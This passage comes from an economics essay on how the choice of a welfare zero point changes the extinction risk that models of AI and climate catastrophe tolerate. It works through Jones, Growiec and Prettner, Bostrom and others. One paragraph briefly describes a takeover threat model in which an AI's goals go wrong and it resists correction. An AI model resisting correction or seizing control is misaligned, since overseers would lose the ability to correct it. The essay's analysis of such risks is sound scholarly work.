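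A constant amount a received every year forever is worth a/r today. An amount that starts at 1 and shrinks by a rate g each year is worth 1/(r + g). With γ at 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, where the 7 is constant and 1/c shrinks as fast as consumption grows. Per person now alive, the two futures are worth

without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 350 − 25 = 325

with AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7.

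The tolerated risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Without AI, the world is already within 25 units of the most that consumption can ever provide, and AI closes two thirds of that gap. The table gives Jones's results for this case and two more optimistic ones.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
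| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a γ of 1.01, which is close to log utility, utility is so far from its ceiling that the future with 10% growth is worth about 1.5 times as much as the future without AI, so a one in three chance of extinction is acceptable. In all three rows, a year of life today is worth 6 years of consumption. The rows differ only in how far utility can rise as consumption grows.

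### Why longer lives justify larger risks

In the last column, AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With γ at 2, r falls from 2% to 1.5%, and the future with AI is worth 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 458. The tolerated risk is 1 − 325/458, or 29%.

Most of this comes from lower mortality rather than higher consumption. If yearly utility were constant, cutting r from 2% to 1.5% would multiply the value of the future by 2/1.5, and the tolerated risk would be 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%. This calculation doesn't depend on γ or the zero point, as long as life is better than death. Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk. Both change people's chances of being alive, whereas extra consumption adds to welfare only through a utility function that is nearly flat.

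Jones's result doesn't require a growing population, although the population does grow in the model because mortality falls while the birth rate stays constant. Houlden (2024), in *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, a discussion of Jones's paper for effective altruists, gets the same 25% for people who discount their own future at 1% a year and whose life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years.

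A doubled lifespan is a bold assumption, but a much smaller improvement also raises the tolerated risk considerably. If AI cut the death rate by only a tenth, from 1% to 0.9%, the future with AI would be worth 7/0.019 − 1/0.119 = 360, and the tolerated risk would be 9.7%. This is twice the risk tolerated without any medical progress, and higher than the 7.1% that infinite consumption would justify.

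### A planner who tolerates almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner consider transformative AI, which they define as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans. In their account, it can cause extinction in two ways. In the first, the AI arrives, takes over and has goals that conflict with human survival from the start. In the second, its goals suit humans at first but go wrong later, because the AI resists correction. If each step has a 50% probability, the first path has a probability of 12.5% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) and the second 6.25%, for a total of about 19%. Estimates by well-known researchers and executives range from below 0.01% to more than 95%, so Growiec and Prettner ask what risk a planner should tolerate rather than trying to settle the actual risk.

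In the case closest to Jones's, the AI either kills everyone immediately or serves human interests forever. Consumption grows by 1.75% a year without a takeover. The main example assumes 30% growth after a successful takeover and a discount rate of 3%. Utility takes the "minus one" form, so life is worth no more than death when consumption, C, is 1.

The paper doesn't give a number for consumption today, but in an earlier section we inferred about 47,000 units from its result for γ = 2. That figure also reproduces published results for the paper's other values of γ (0.7, 1 and 1.5) and for discount rates from 0.2% to 5%. For example, with log utility each future is worth log(C)/0.03 plus the growth rate divided by 0.03², where C is today's consumption. If C is 47,000, the future without AI is worth 378.0 and the future with AI 691.9, so the tolerated risk is 45.4%, which matches the published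 figure. A single number is unlikely to fit so many results by chance. If the inference is right, the paper puts neutral consumption at 1/47,000 of today's consumption, compared with 1/7 in Jones's calibration for γ = 2.

The next table keeps Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates but changes the zero point of welfare. The last column sets the zero point so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as in Jones.

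| γ | Published tolerated risk | Value of a year of life implied by C = 47,000, in years of consumption | Tolerated risk if a year of life is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 432 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 7.8% |

The middle row is the paper's preferred case. (One passage gives this result as 0.0028%, a misprint for the 0.28% in the paper's table and discussion.) Moving the zero makes a modest difference with log utility, but it multiplies the tolerated risk by nearly 7,000 when γ is 2. Switching from Jones's growth and discount rates to Growiec and Prettner's only raises the tolerated risk from 4.9% to 7.8%, so differences between the scenarios can't explain why Growiec and Prettner's planner is so much more cautious.

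The third column is a good reason to prefer Jones's zero. If a year of life were worth 47,000 years of consumption, the value of a statistical life for an American who consumes $40,000 a year and has 40 years left would be about $75 billion, compared with the $10 million that government agencies use. Even infinite consumption would justify a risk of death of only 1 in 47,000, so no wage could persuade someone with this utility function to take a job with a 1 in 10,000 risk, yet millions of people take such jobs. The preferred case, γ = 1.5, also implies too high a value, almost $700 million. With log utility the figure is about $17 million, which is plausible.

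Other results in the paper change in the same way. If AI were certain to cause extinction at a known date, the planner in the preferred case would adopt it only if that date were at least 196 years away. At a 3% discount rate, the years after that make up 0.28% of the value of the future, so this is nearly the same calculation as the one for the tolerated risk. If a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, the minimum falls to 63 years. This is still hardly cautious, since many children alive at the takeover would live to see the extinction.

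Growiec and Prettner also calculate, using log utility, that people would give up 87.5% of their consumption each year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. The share they keep is e^(−0.1 × (log C + 0.3/0.03)), which is 12.5% when log C is 10.76. If log C is 6 instead, they keep 20% and still give up 80%. The paper's argument that society spends far too little on AI safety therefore depends much less on the zero point than its figures for tolerated risk do.

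With log utility, a more patient planner would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction. The paper states this as a general result, but its own results show the opposite when γ is 2, where lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% reduces the tolerated risk from 0.00115% to 0.0002%. Utility has a ceiling in that case, so faster growth brings most of its benefits early, while extinction also takes away all later years, which a patient planner weighs more heavily.

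### Moving only the zero

To isolate the effect of the zero, we can go back to Jones's model with γ at 2 and change nothing except neutral consumption. As before, growth is 10% with AI and 2% without it, r is 2%, and AI does not affect mortality. Utility is 1/z − 1/c, so the two futures are worth

without AI: (1/z)/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 50/z − 25

with AI: (1/z)/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 50/z − 8.33.

The tolerated risk is the difference between them divided by the value of the future with AI:

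16.67 / (50/z − 8.33) = 2z / (6 − z).

With z at 1/7, this is (2/7) / (41/7) = 2/41, or 4.9%, which is Jones's result. The table also shows the tolerated risk if AI halves the death rate, and the tolerated risk with log utility and the same neutral consumption. With log utility, the formula is 4 / (5 − log z).

| Neutral consumption as a share of today's (z) | Dollars a year | γ = 2 | γ = 2, half the death rate | γ = 1 |
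|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/47,000 | $0.85 | 0.0007% | 25% | 25% |
| 1/7 | $5,714 | 4.9% | 29% | 58% |
| 1/2 | $20,000 | 18% | 40% | 70% |
| 1 | $40,000 | 40% | 57% | 80% |
| 2 | $80,000 | 100% | 100% | 93% |

When neutral consumption is twice today's level, people today have lives worse than death, but 2% growth will lift their descendants above the zero point in about 35 years. With γ at 2, the negative welfare of the early years exactly cancels the positive welfare of the later ones, so the future without AI has zero value and the planner would lose nothing through extinction. If neutral consumption were any higher, extinction would be better than carrying on without AI.

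Moving the zero point of welfare can have as large an effect as changing γ. Jones emphasises that going from γ = 2 to near-log utility raises the tolerated risk from 4.9% to 35%. Raising neutral consumption from $5,714 to about $35,800 produces the same increase with γ still at 2. Going from γ = 2 to γ = 3 lowers the tolerated risk by as much as reducing neutral consumption to about $2,200 would.

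We are more uncertain about the curvature, γ, than about the value of a year of life, v. When γ = 2, the tolerated risk is 2 / (6v + 5). The estimates of v in the section on the value of a statistical life ran from 2.8 to about 15, which gives tolerated risks from 9% down to 2%. Anyone who accepts these estimates can rule out the first row and the last three rows for the average American. For the same person, moving γ between 1 and 3 changes the tolerated risk by a factor of almost 20.

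The table's higher values of z are less far-fetched for poorer people, because z is neutral consumption divided by a person's own consumption. If neutral consumption is $5,714 a year, someone who consumes $10,000 has a z of 0.57 and a tolerated risk of 21%, while someone who consumes $2,857 has a z of 2, which falls in the last row.

Where the zero is set can also determine whether a given risk is acceptable. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With γ at 2 and no effect on mortality, a 5% risk is acceptable if neutral consumption is above about $5,900, and a 10% risk if it is above about $11,400. Jones calibrates it at $5,714, just below the first threshold, so a reader who believes the 5% estimate should reject the gamble.

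If AI halves the death rate, the zero point matters much less. The tolerated risk of extinction is then 25% even in the first row, where a planner interested only in consumption would accept less than one chance in 100,000. A disagreement about what AI will do for medicine can therefore matter more than one about which lives are worth living, at least for anyone who puts the neutral level well below today's living standards.

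### Whether the curve can stay fixed

These calculations all depend on a utility function with a ceiling that never moves. Critics have questioned both parts of that assumption.

Lashkari (2025), in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, a set of conference slides on Jones's later paper, infers γ from how fast the value of a statistical life rises with income, and gets only 0.3 to 0.8. The slides don't apply these values to Jones's richer model, where they would make any extinction risk short of certainty acceptable. When γ is below 1, utility eventually grows at (1 − γ) times the growth rate of consumption. If consumption grows at 10% a year, a γ of 0.8 makes utility grow at 2%, which exactly offsets the discount rate, and lower values make it grow faster. The future with AI is therefore infinitely valuable for every γ in Lashkari's range. Few people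 would accept that conclusion, and the estimates of γ come from ordinary differences in income, which are weak evidence about life at a hundred times today's consumption.

The economist Philip Trammell questions the fixed ceiling. In the talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines a society whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists would probably have found, as economists do today, that welfare approaches a limit as consumption grows. But that limit would only have been how good life can be with unlimited horses. Trammell and Jones (2026) give a real example in *When GDP Misleads*. Nathan Rothschild died of an infection in 1836 despite his enormous wealth, because nobody had invented a cure. They conclude that new and better goods are central to rising utility.

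If AI brings new kinds of goods, the ceiling may rise. Suppose it rises from 7 to 7.7 as soon as society adopts the AI, and the world without AI gets no such goods. With γ at 2, the future with AI is worth 7.7/0.02 − 8.3 = 376.7, and the tolerated risk rises from 4.9% to 13.7%. A 10% higher ceiling therefore raises the tolerated risk more than infinite quantities of today's goods, which raise it only to 7.1%. The comparison favors AI, since people would also invent things without it. But it makes the low figures for γ = 2 and γ = 3 look less secure, because they depend on the assumption that more consumption can add little to welfare.

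In *Utility Growth and the VSL*, Trammell proposes a way to measure how fast utility rises without assuming a fixed utility curve. The value of a year of life is utility divided by marginal utility, so utility's growth rate is the growth rate of that value plus the growth rate of marginal utility. The growth rate of marginal utility can be inferred from people's saving, and should equal their discount rate minus the interest rate. If the value of a year of life rose by 3% a year, people discounted the future at 2% and the interest rate were 4%, utility would be growing by 3 + 2 − 4 = 1% a year. In Jones's calibration, 2% annual growth in consumption currently raises utility by only 2%/6, or 0.33%, a year. Evidence of faster utility growth would suggest that Jones's model leaves out something that makes life better, such as new goods. Trammell's method still has to set the utility of death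 at zero, because percentage changes in utility are meaningless without a zero point.

### Penalties, pauses and a larger population

A commenter in the online discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth* objects that many of the model's important inputs are unknown or matters of opinion, such as whether extinction should carry an extra penalty beyond everyone's utility falling to zero. Lashkari similarly asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of all individuals.

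Adding a penalty for extinction has the same effect on the tolerated risk as lowering the zero point of welfare. Suppose that extinction is as bad in itself as the whole future with AI is good, so it scores −341.7 instead of 0. With γ at 2, the tolerated risk is then 16.7 / 683.3, or 2.4%, half of Jones's figure. Adding 341.7 to both futures and leaving extinction at 0 gives the same answer. Spread over all future years at a 2% discount rate, that is an extra 6.83 a year, which raises the life constant from 7 to 13.83 and lowers neutral consumption from $5,714 to about $2,900. Someone who finds Jones's figures too tolerant can therefore argue either that extinction is especially bad or that the neutral level should be lower. The reasons for these two views differ, but both can lead to the same tolerated risk.

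Houlden changes the simple model so that the economy grows by 2% a year even when the AI is off. Stopping the AI then no longer means stagnation, so there is less reason to keep running it. With near-log utility and a 1% yearly risk, the planner runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37, which lowers the total risk from about 31% to 14%. With more sharply curved utility functions, adding this growth generally has a small effect.

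Houlden also considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, when the AI would bring 30% growth. The pause improves welfare only if utility is not too sharply curved and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. The gain is at most about 3.3% of the value of the future, and in the other cases the pause lowers that value by up to about 0.4%. Houlden's separate results on the best length for a pause need more caution, because Houlden reported in 2025 that the code had found local instead of global optima. The corrected version favours a pause in some further cases.

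Whether a delay is worthwhile also depends on the zero point. In Jones's richer model, with γ at 2, a 5% risk of extinction and 2% growth during the delay, waiting one year is worthwhile if it reduces the risk to 4.9% or less, assuming neutral consumption is 1/7 of today's. If neutral consumption equals today's, the risk would have to fall to 3.5%. A lower zero point makes the lives at stake more valuable, so a smaller reduction in risk is enough to justify the delay.

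*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, by the blogger harsimony (2024), lets AI affect population growth. In Jones's original model, the highest acceptable extinction risk is 30% if AI makes consumption infinite and halves the death rate. If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable risk rises to 52%. It falls to 36% if welfare depends on the logarithm of population, and to 8% if welfare depends on a constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) function of population.

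The logarithmic version makes the same mistake with population that choosing a unit can cause with consumption. harsimony sets today's population to 1 for convenience, reasoning that shifting a utility function doesn't matter. But log 1 is 0, so people alive today contribute nothing, and all the value comes from those added later. With a 3% discount rate and consumption already at its ceiling, each future's value is proportional to log N + n/0.03, where N is today's population and n its growth rate. If N is 1, raising n from 1% to 2% doubles this sum, which would justify a 50% risk. If N is 8 billion, log N is 22.8, the same increase in n raises the sum only from 23.1 to 23.5, and the tolerated risk is 1.4%. The 36% and the 8% are also not comparable, because the CRRA figure uses the actual population.

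Other causes of extinction affect the result through the discount rate. In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), Growiec and Prettner show that a person who faces a yearly extinction risk M and an ordinary risk of death m should discount each year by the factor (1 − M)(1 − m). Someone who takes these other dangers seriously therefore gives the future less weight and has less reason to protect it. Adding a 1% yearly extinction risk from other causes to Jones's model raises r from 2% to 3%, and with γ at 2, the tolerated risk from AI rises from 4.9% to 5.5%. This assumes that AI doesn't change the other risks. Growiec and Prettner note that AI could lower them, for example by designing vaccines, or raise them by designing pathogens.

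### When the risk is uncertain and nobody is in charge

In the models so far, the planner knows the probability of catastrophe. Lashkari suggests considering a planner who is averse to ambiguity and so judges each option by the worst probability that can't be ruled out. In Jones's simple model, such a planner would treat a yearly risk of "1% or 2%" as 2%. With log utility, a planner facing a 1% risk would choose 40 years of rapid growth, but one facing a 2% risk would never start. The ambiguity-averse planner therefore needs to know less about the zero point of welfare, because lowering the value of a year of life from 6 to 5.1 would not change the decision.

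In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) avoids having to set a zero point of welfare by never combining benefits and risks. Gan models an AI laboratory that divides its computing power between customers, capabilities research and safety research. A regulator wants to limit both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the delay to progress, but doesn't know how much protection safety research will provide. In one scenario, developing at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. An alternative policy puts all computing power into safety research at first, then follows the full-speed path while spare power still goes to safety. This policy leaves an 8% risk even if safety research is only just productive enough for it to work. Customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years.

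Gan reports the two figures separately, without converting one into the other. People with different zeros can therefore use the same results, but they still need to set their own zero to choose a policy. They also can't simply multiply the value of services by the probability of survival, because a service value of zero means receiving no AI services, which is how everyone lived until recently and is not nearly as bad as being dead.

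Even if people agreed on how much risk to tolerate, that might not affect what happens. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model competing firms and find that in a large enough market they race to build advanced AI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. Growiec and Prettner warn that the decision may fall to a few political leaders or company executives who are unusually willing to take risks. If such people behave as though γ were 1 or lower, they would accept a 36% risk in the same model in which a planner with a γ of 2 would accept only 4.9%.

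## Models that count future people

The AI models of Jones and of Growiec and Prettner measure welfare from the same zero for a person born a century from now as for a person alive today. Anyone who accepts a critical level above the neutral level needs two zeros, one at the point where death is no loss for present people and one at the critical level for future people.

### Two zeros in one calculation

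Suppose the present generation would be followed by ten more of the same size. Everyone in all eleven generations will live at 7 without a new technology and at 9 with it, unless it kills everyone now alive and so prevents the rest. Death is at 0 for present people, and q is the critical level for future people. The two outcomes in which humanity survives are worth

without the technology: 7 + 10 × (7 − q) = 77 − 10q

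with the technology: 9 + 10 × (9 − q) = 99 − 10q.

Extinction is worth 0, so the tolerated risk is the gain, 22, divided by 99 − 10q. If q is 5, the tolerated risk is 22/49, or about 45%.

The last column of the table differs only in assuming that future generations reach 9 even without the gamble, perhaps because someone will later develop a safer version of the technology. Only the present generation then gains from the gamble, so the tolerated risk is 2 / (99 − 10q).

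| Critical level (q) | Value without the technology | Tolerated risk if all generations gain | Tolerated risk if only the present one gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77 | 22% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 57 | 28% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 27 | 45% | 4.1% |
| 7 | 7 | 76% | 6.9% |
| 7.7 | 0 | 100% | 9.1% |
| 9 | −13 | extinction beats the status quo | 22% |

At a critical level of 7.7, each future generation living at 7 counts as −0.7. Ten of them cancel the present generation's 7 points, so the status quo has a total value of zero and any risk is acceptable. Present people have good lives and want to keep them, but under this model it is acceptable to sacrifice those lives to prevent later ones that would also be good for the people living them.

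If only present people count, the tolerated risk is 2/9, or 22%. Adding ten generations with a critical level of 0 leaves this figure unchanged if they share the gains, because the gain and the loss grow by the same factor. The figure falls to 2% if those generations would have done just as well without the gamble. How much counting future people lowers the tolerated risk therefore depends largely on whether the technology gives them anything they would otherwise lack.

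The number of future generations matters too. With 100 instead of ten, the status quo is worth nothing at a critical level of 7.07, and this threshold approaches 7 as the number grows. A modeller who chooses the number is also making a claim about later dangers. Mogensen points out that we shouldn't assume humanity dies out immediately after surviving some period, so the value of surviving depends on how long humanity is likely to last afterwards. With a constant extinction risk of 0.1% a year, the expected future is about 1,000 years, or 40 generations of 25 years.

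### The zero in a model of climate collapse

Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2014), in *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?*, model an economy in which a larger stock of carbon raises the yearly probability of an irreversible collapse. A planner can reduce this probability by giving up some output to use cleaner technology. Tripling the carbon stock adds 0.01 percentage points to the yearly probability of collapse in their low-risk case and 1 percentage point in their high-risk case.

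They set the zero of utility at the welfare people would have after the collapse, expressed as a level of consumption. Their main value is $1,000 a year, compared with about $6,500 today. They also try $500, for more severe poverty, and $10, which they suggest could represent extinction. Present and future people share this zero, so it is both a neutral level and a critical level.

Their utility function is CRRA with γ at 2.1. Utility is (z^(−1.1) − c^(−1.1)) / 1.1, where c is consumption in thousands of dollars and z is the consumption level at which utility is zero. The table shows this utility for a person with today's average consumption. The last column divides it by c^(−1.1) to give the value of a year of life in years of consumption.

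| Consumption at which utility is zero | Utility today | Implied value of a year of life |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.79 | 6 |
| $500 | 1.83 | 14 |
| $10 | 144 | 1,130 |

Lowering the zero from $1,000 to $500 makes a collapse 2.3 times as bad, but Bommier and colleagues find that it changes the best policy relatively little. Lowering the zero to $10 makes a collapse about 180 times as bad and calls for drastic cuts in emissions. They report that a $10 zero with the low risk gives roughly the same policy as a $1,000 zero with a risk 100 times higher. This makes sense because expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size.

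One reason to doubt the $10 zero is that it implies a year of life is worth 1,130 years of consumption. Estimates from American wages run from about 3 to 15 years, a range that includes the values implied by zeros of $1,000 and $500. A critical level for future people could differ from the zero inferred from wages, but philosophers who separate the two usually put the critical level higher, which would make extinction less bad.

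The paper mainly compares two ways of adding up utility over time. The usual way sums each year's utility, discounted here at 1.5% a year. The alternative takes the undiscounted sum S of all utility before the collapse and scores it as (1 − e^(−εS)) / ε, where ε is a small positive number. This puts a ceiling on the value of history, so the planner is averse to the risk that history will be short. The two methods can produce the same interest rate and almost the same growth path when nobody can affect the risk of collapse.

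The two planners disagree once pollution affects the risk. With the low risk and the $1,000 zero, the planner who discounts stays close to business as usual and never uses the cleaner technology. The planner with the ceiling starts cleaning up after 15 periods and keeps the carbon stock below twice its pre-industrial level. Switching from the first planner to the second has about the same effect as multiplying the risk by 100. If the ordinary discount rate is 0.1% instead of 1.5%, the two planners choose very similar policies, mainly because the discounting planner becomes more cautious. A reader who sees only the recommended policy can't tell whether it came from a low zero, a high risk, a low discount rate or an aversion to short histories.

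### Population size and the carbon budget

Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2017), in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, put a critical level into the formula explicitly. If humanity's future contains N people in total, its value is

N^(β − 1) × the sum over all N people of [u(c) − u(q)].

Here c is a person's consumption, and q is now a level of consumption too. The number β sets how much population size matters. When β is 1, the formula is critical-level utilitarianism and q is the critical level. When β is 0, the formula gives average utility minus u(q). The model doesn't discount later generations for being later, but it includes a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from causes other than warming, which lowers the expected weight of distant generations. Each degree of warming above 1°C adds b to the yearly risk.

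They compare business as usual with policies that limit warming to 3°C or 2°C. They vary β, b and the curvature of utility, which corresponds to γ and which they interpret as aversion to inequality. With β at 1, γ at 2 and ordinary climate damage ignored, business as usual ranks above the 3°C policy only when b is exactly zero. A b of one in ten million reverses the ranking. The calculation has to run for at least 10,000 years, because a shorter one leaves out later generations and can wrongly favour business as usual.

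The weight on population size, β, matters only when the risk, b, is small but not zero. With γ at 1.5 and climate damage included, the 2°C policy ranks above the 3°C policy for every β if b is at least one in 100,000. If b is one in ten million, the 2°C policy ranks higher only when β is 0.9 or more. If b is zero, the 3°C policy ranks higher for every β.

These comparisons hold the critical level fixed, but the formula shows the effect of changing it. With β at 0, the formula subtracts the same u(q) from every possible future, long or short, so q cannot change any decision. Extinction is then bad only because later generations would have been richer and raised the average. With β at 1, q still cancels out of the consumption part of the comparison and affects only the value of survival, where each additional person contributes u(c) − u(q).

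Suppose γ is 2 and future people will consume ten times as much as people today. If q is a seventh of today's consumption, each future person contributes 7 − 0.1 = 6.9 a year. If q equals today's consumption, the contribution is 0.9, and if q is five times today's consumption, it is 0.1. Raising q from a seventh of today's consumption to today's level makes survival about 8 times less valuable, which has roughly the same effect as making the climate-related risk 8 times smaller. This is a modest change compared with the range of b that Méjean and colleagues test, from one in ten million to one in a hundred. The critical level q becomes decisive when it is close to future living standards. If it is above them, each future life counts as a loss, and the effect of climate policy on survival becomes an argument against the policy.

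Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, in *When opposites attract*, use the same formula to choose among 250 carbon budgets, from 400 to 5,800 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2015 and 2250. The smallest is consistent with 1.5°C of warming and the largest with more than 6°C. With γ at 2.5 and β at 0.5, raising b from zero to one in ten million cuts the best budget from 4,600 to 2,800 billion tonnes. With b at one in ten million and γ at 3, moving from average to total utilitarianism cuts the best budget from 5,000 to less than 1,600 billion tonnes. Once b reaches one in a thousand, the smallest budget is best for every β and γ they consider. But when b is one in ten, a larger budget is better, because future people are so unlikely to exist that the planner favours consumption now.

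Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2023) also find, in *Opposite ethical views converge under the threat of catastrophic climate change*, that both low and high aversion to inequality favour tight budgets when β is above 0. This is because low aversion gives more weight to climate damage suffered by richer future people, while high aversion gives less weight to ordinary damage but more to the catastrophe.

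This agreement may depend on what stays fixed as γ changes. If the zero point q stays at a seventh of today's consumption, a year of life today is worth 1.9 years of consumption when γ is 1, 6 when γ is 2 and 24 when γ is 3. Greater aversion to inequality therefore also raises the value of survival. Jones instead keeps a year of life today worth 6 years of consumption, which requires changing q whenever γ changes. A future year at ten times today's consumption is then worth 8.3 years of today's consumption when γ is 1, 6.9 when γ is 2 and 6.5 when γ is 3. Because the value of survival no longer rises with γ, people who are very averse to inequality lose an important reason to favour a tight budget.

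### Patience and longer lives

In Jones's model of AI, concern for the far future calls for caution about extinction if AI affects only consumption. Jones lowers the effective discount rate, r, from 2% to 0.55% a year and considers AI that immediately makes consumption infinite. The table shows the tolerated risk with and without a halving of the death rate.

| γ | Same death rate, r = 2% | Same death rate, r = 0.55% | Death rate halved, ordinary discounting | Death rate halved, low discounting |
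|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93% | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 3.1% | 30% | 91% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 27% | 91% |

With γ at 2, the future with AI is worth 7/r, and the future without it falls short of that by 1/(r + 0.02). At an r of 0.55%, the future with AI is worth 1,273 and the shortfall is 39, so the tolerated risk is 39/1,273, or 3.1%. As r approaches zero, the value of the future with AI grows without limit, but the shortfall never exceeds 50 because future people would eventually have become rich anyway, as in the last column of the worked example. The tolerated risk therefore approaches zero. The same happens with any fixed zero point below the ceiling, although a higher zero point means that the risk starts from a higher figure.

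Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% reverses the result. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so the population grows faster forever and r falls from 0.55% to 0.05%. The future with AI is then worth 7/0.0005 = 14,000, compared with 1,273 − 39 = 1,234 without it, so the tolerated risk is 1 − 1,234/14,000, or 91%. Almost all of the gain comes from additional person-years. With AI, there are 2,000 discounted person-years for each person now alive, compared with 182 without it.

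The result depends on those extra years being good, but hardly on how good they are. Suppose we subtract 6 from the utility of every year, so that a year at today's American standard of living is worth 0. A year at the ceiling is then worth 1 instead of 7. The future with AI is worth 2,000 and the future without it is worth 182 − 39 = 143, so the tolerated risk is 93%, barely higher than before. If we subtracted more than 7, every additional year would make the world worse, and a longer or larger future would be a reason against survival.

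The assumption about births is just as important. If people responded to longer lives by having fewer children, so that the population grew no faster than it would without AI, r would stay at 0.55% and the tolerated risk would again be 3.1%. People would live twice as long, but the model would count no extra person-years because fewer people would be born.

Jones anticipates part of this concern with another example, in which AI lets people live for 200 years instead of 100, at the same yearly utility and without discounting. The same number of people are born each year, so AI lengthens lives without creating additional people. A utilitarian would still accept a 50% risk of extinction to double everyone's lifespan. This figure depends on the second century of life being as good as the first. If it were only half as good, a life would be worth 1.5 times as much as before, and the tolerated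 risk would be 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%.

A critical level can raise the tolerated extinction risk above 50% if it is subtracted once per life rather than from every year. Suppose yearly utility is 6, so a 100-year life without AI is worth 600 and a 200-year life with it is worth 1,200. Subtracting 3 from every year halves both values and leaves the tolerated risk at 50%. Critical-level utilitarians usually subtract once per life instead, which favours a few long lives over many short ones and so justifies more risk for longer lives. If they subtract 300, the lives are worth 300 and 900, and the tolerated risk is 1 − 300/900, or 67%. If they subtract 600, the shorter lives add nothing, and any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable.

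### Whether present lives are enough

Governments could avoid most of these questions if the lives of people now alive already justified a great deal of prevention, as Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley have argued. The value of a statistical life makes this plausible. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 0.1% risk of death is worth $10,000 to each American, or about 12% of a year's GDP per person.

Studies of smaller catastrophes support the same conclusion. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2019) use the value of a statistical life to estimate that society would pay 10% or more of annual consumption to avoid major pandemics. The risk of an economic contraction accounts for part of this figure. Their earlier paper, *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, explains that deaths matter so much because they cause a total loss of utility for part of the population, while lower consumption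 causes only a marginal loss. Its example is the Spanish flu of 1918–1919, which killed 3 to 5% of people in the developed world.

Suppose utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and equals 1 today, so people have a utility of 6. If everyone loses 4% of their consumption, utility falls by 1/0.96 − 1, or about 0.04 each. If 4% of people die, the average loss is 0.04 × 6 = 0.24. Everyone would have to lose about 19% of their consumption for the loss to be as large. The calculation needs a zero for the people who die but no critical level, and it leaves out the children they would have had.

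The reply is therefore strong when it is applied to spending on prevention. In Jones's model, the best level of spending on AI safety was 15.8% of GDP when future people weren't counted and 29.5% when they were. Governments that spend far less than either figure don't need to settle the critical level before spending more, though they would need to settle it to know when to stop.

Some protective measures also do little for present people. Suppose a shelter could keep 10,000 people alive through a catastrophe that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. It would save ten lives in expectation, worth $100 million at $10 million each. If it cost $1 billion, present lives alone would not justify it. But the survivors might rebuild and have descendants for thousands of years, so the case for the shelter would depend almost entirely on what those descendants' lives are worth.

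The reply is weakest for decisions about dangerous gambles, because present people may be the ones who gain from them. In the worked example where later generations would reach 9 anyway, a government that considered only present people would accept a 22% risk of extinction. If it also counted ten future generations with a critical level of 0, it would accept only 2%.

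## Models that count the life-years of people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks what risk of extinction from AI would be worth taking if only people alive today counted. He had earlier argued that extinction would be so bad mainly because of the vast number of people who might otherwise live in the future. He calls the new approach person-affecting and leaves future generations to later work. The model needs no critical level because it doesn't value adding anyone, but it still needs a zero point to weigh years of life against being dead.

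### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom estimates that people have about 40 years left to live on average, by subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from the world's life expectancy of 73 and rounding. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, might develop medicine that keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People would then live for another 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400, years on average. If launching the AI kills everyone at once with probability x, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when x is below about 97%. Bostrom therefore compares the decision to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

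The general version adds the quality of life. Write q0 and q1 for the quality of a year before and after a successful launch, and m0 and m1 for the yearly death rates. A constant death rate m gives a life expectancy of 1/m, so the status quo is worth q0/m0 and the launch is worth (1 − x) × q1/m1. The launch is better when

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0).

The right-hand side is the tolerated risk. It is 97.1% if quality stays the same, 98.6% if life becomes twice as good and 99.7% if it becomes ten times as good. Bostrom also considers a launch that adds only 20 years, for a total of 60. The tolerated risk is then 33%, 67% and 93% for the same three levels of quality.

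### What "twice as good" means

The formula depends on the ratio of q1 to q0, and this ratio has no meaning until we fix the zero point. Suppose a successful launch would raise people from 7 to 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. If the zero point is at 0, life becomes about 1.3 times as good (9/7). If it is at 5, life becomes twice as good (4/2). The table applies the formula to this rise for three life expectancies after a successful launch.

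| Zero point | Ratio of q1 to q0 | 40 years (no gain) | 60 years | 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 22% | 48% | 97.8% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 29% | 52% | 98.0% |
| 5 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 98.6% |
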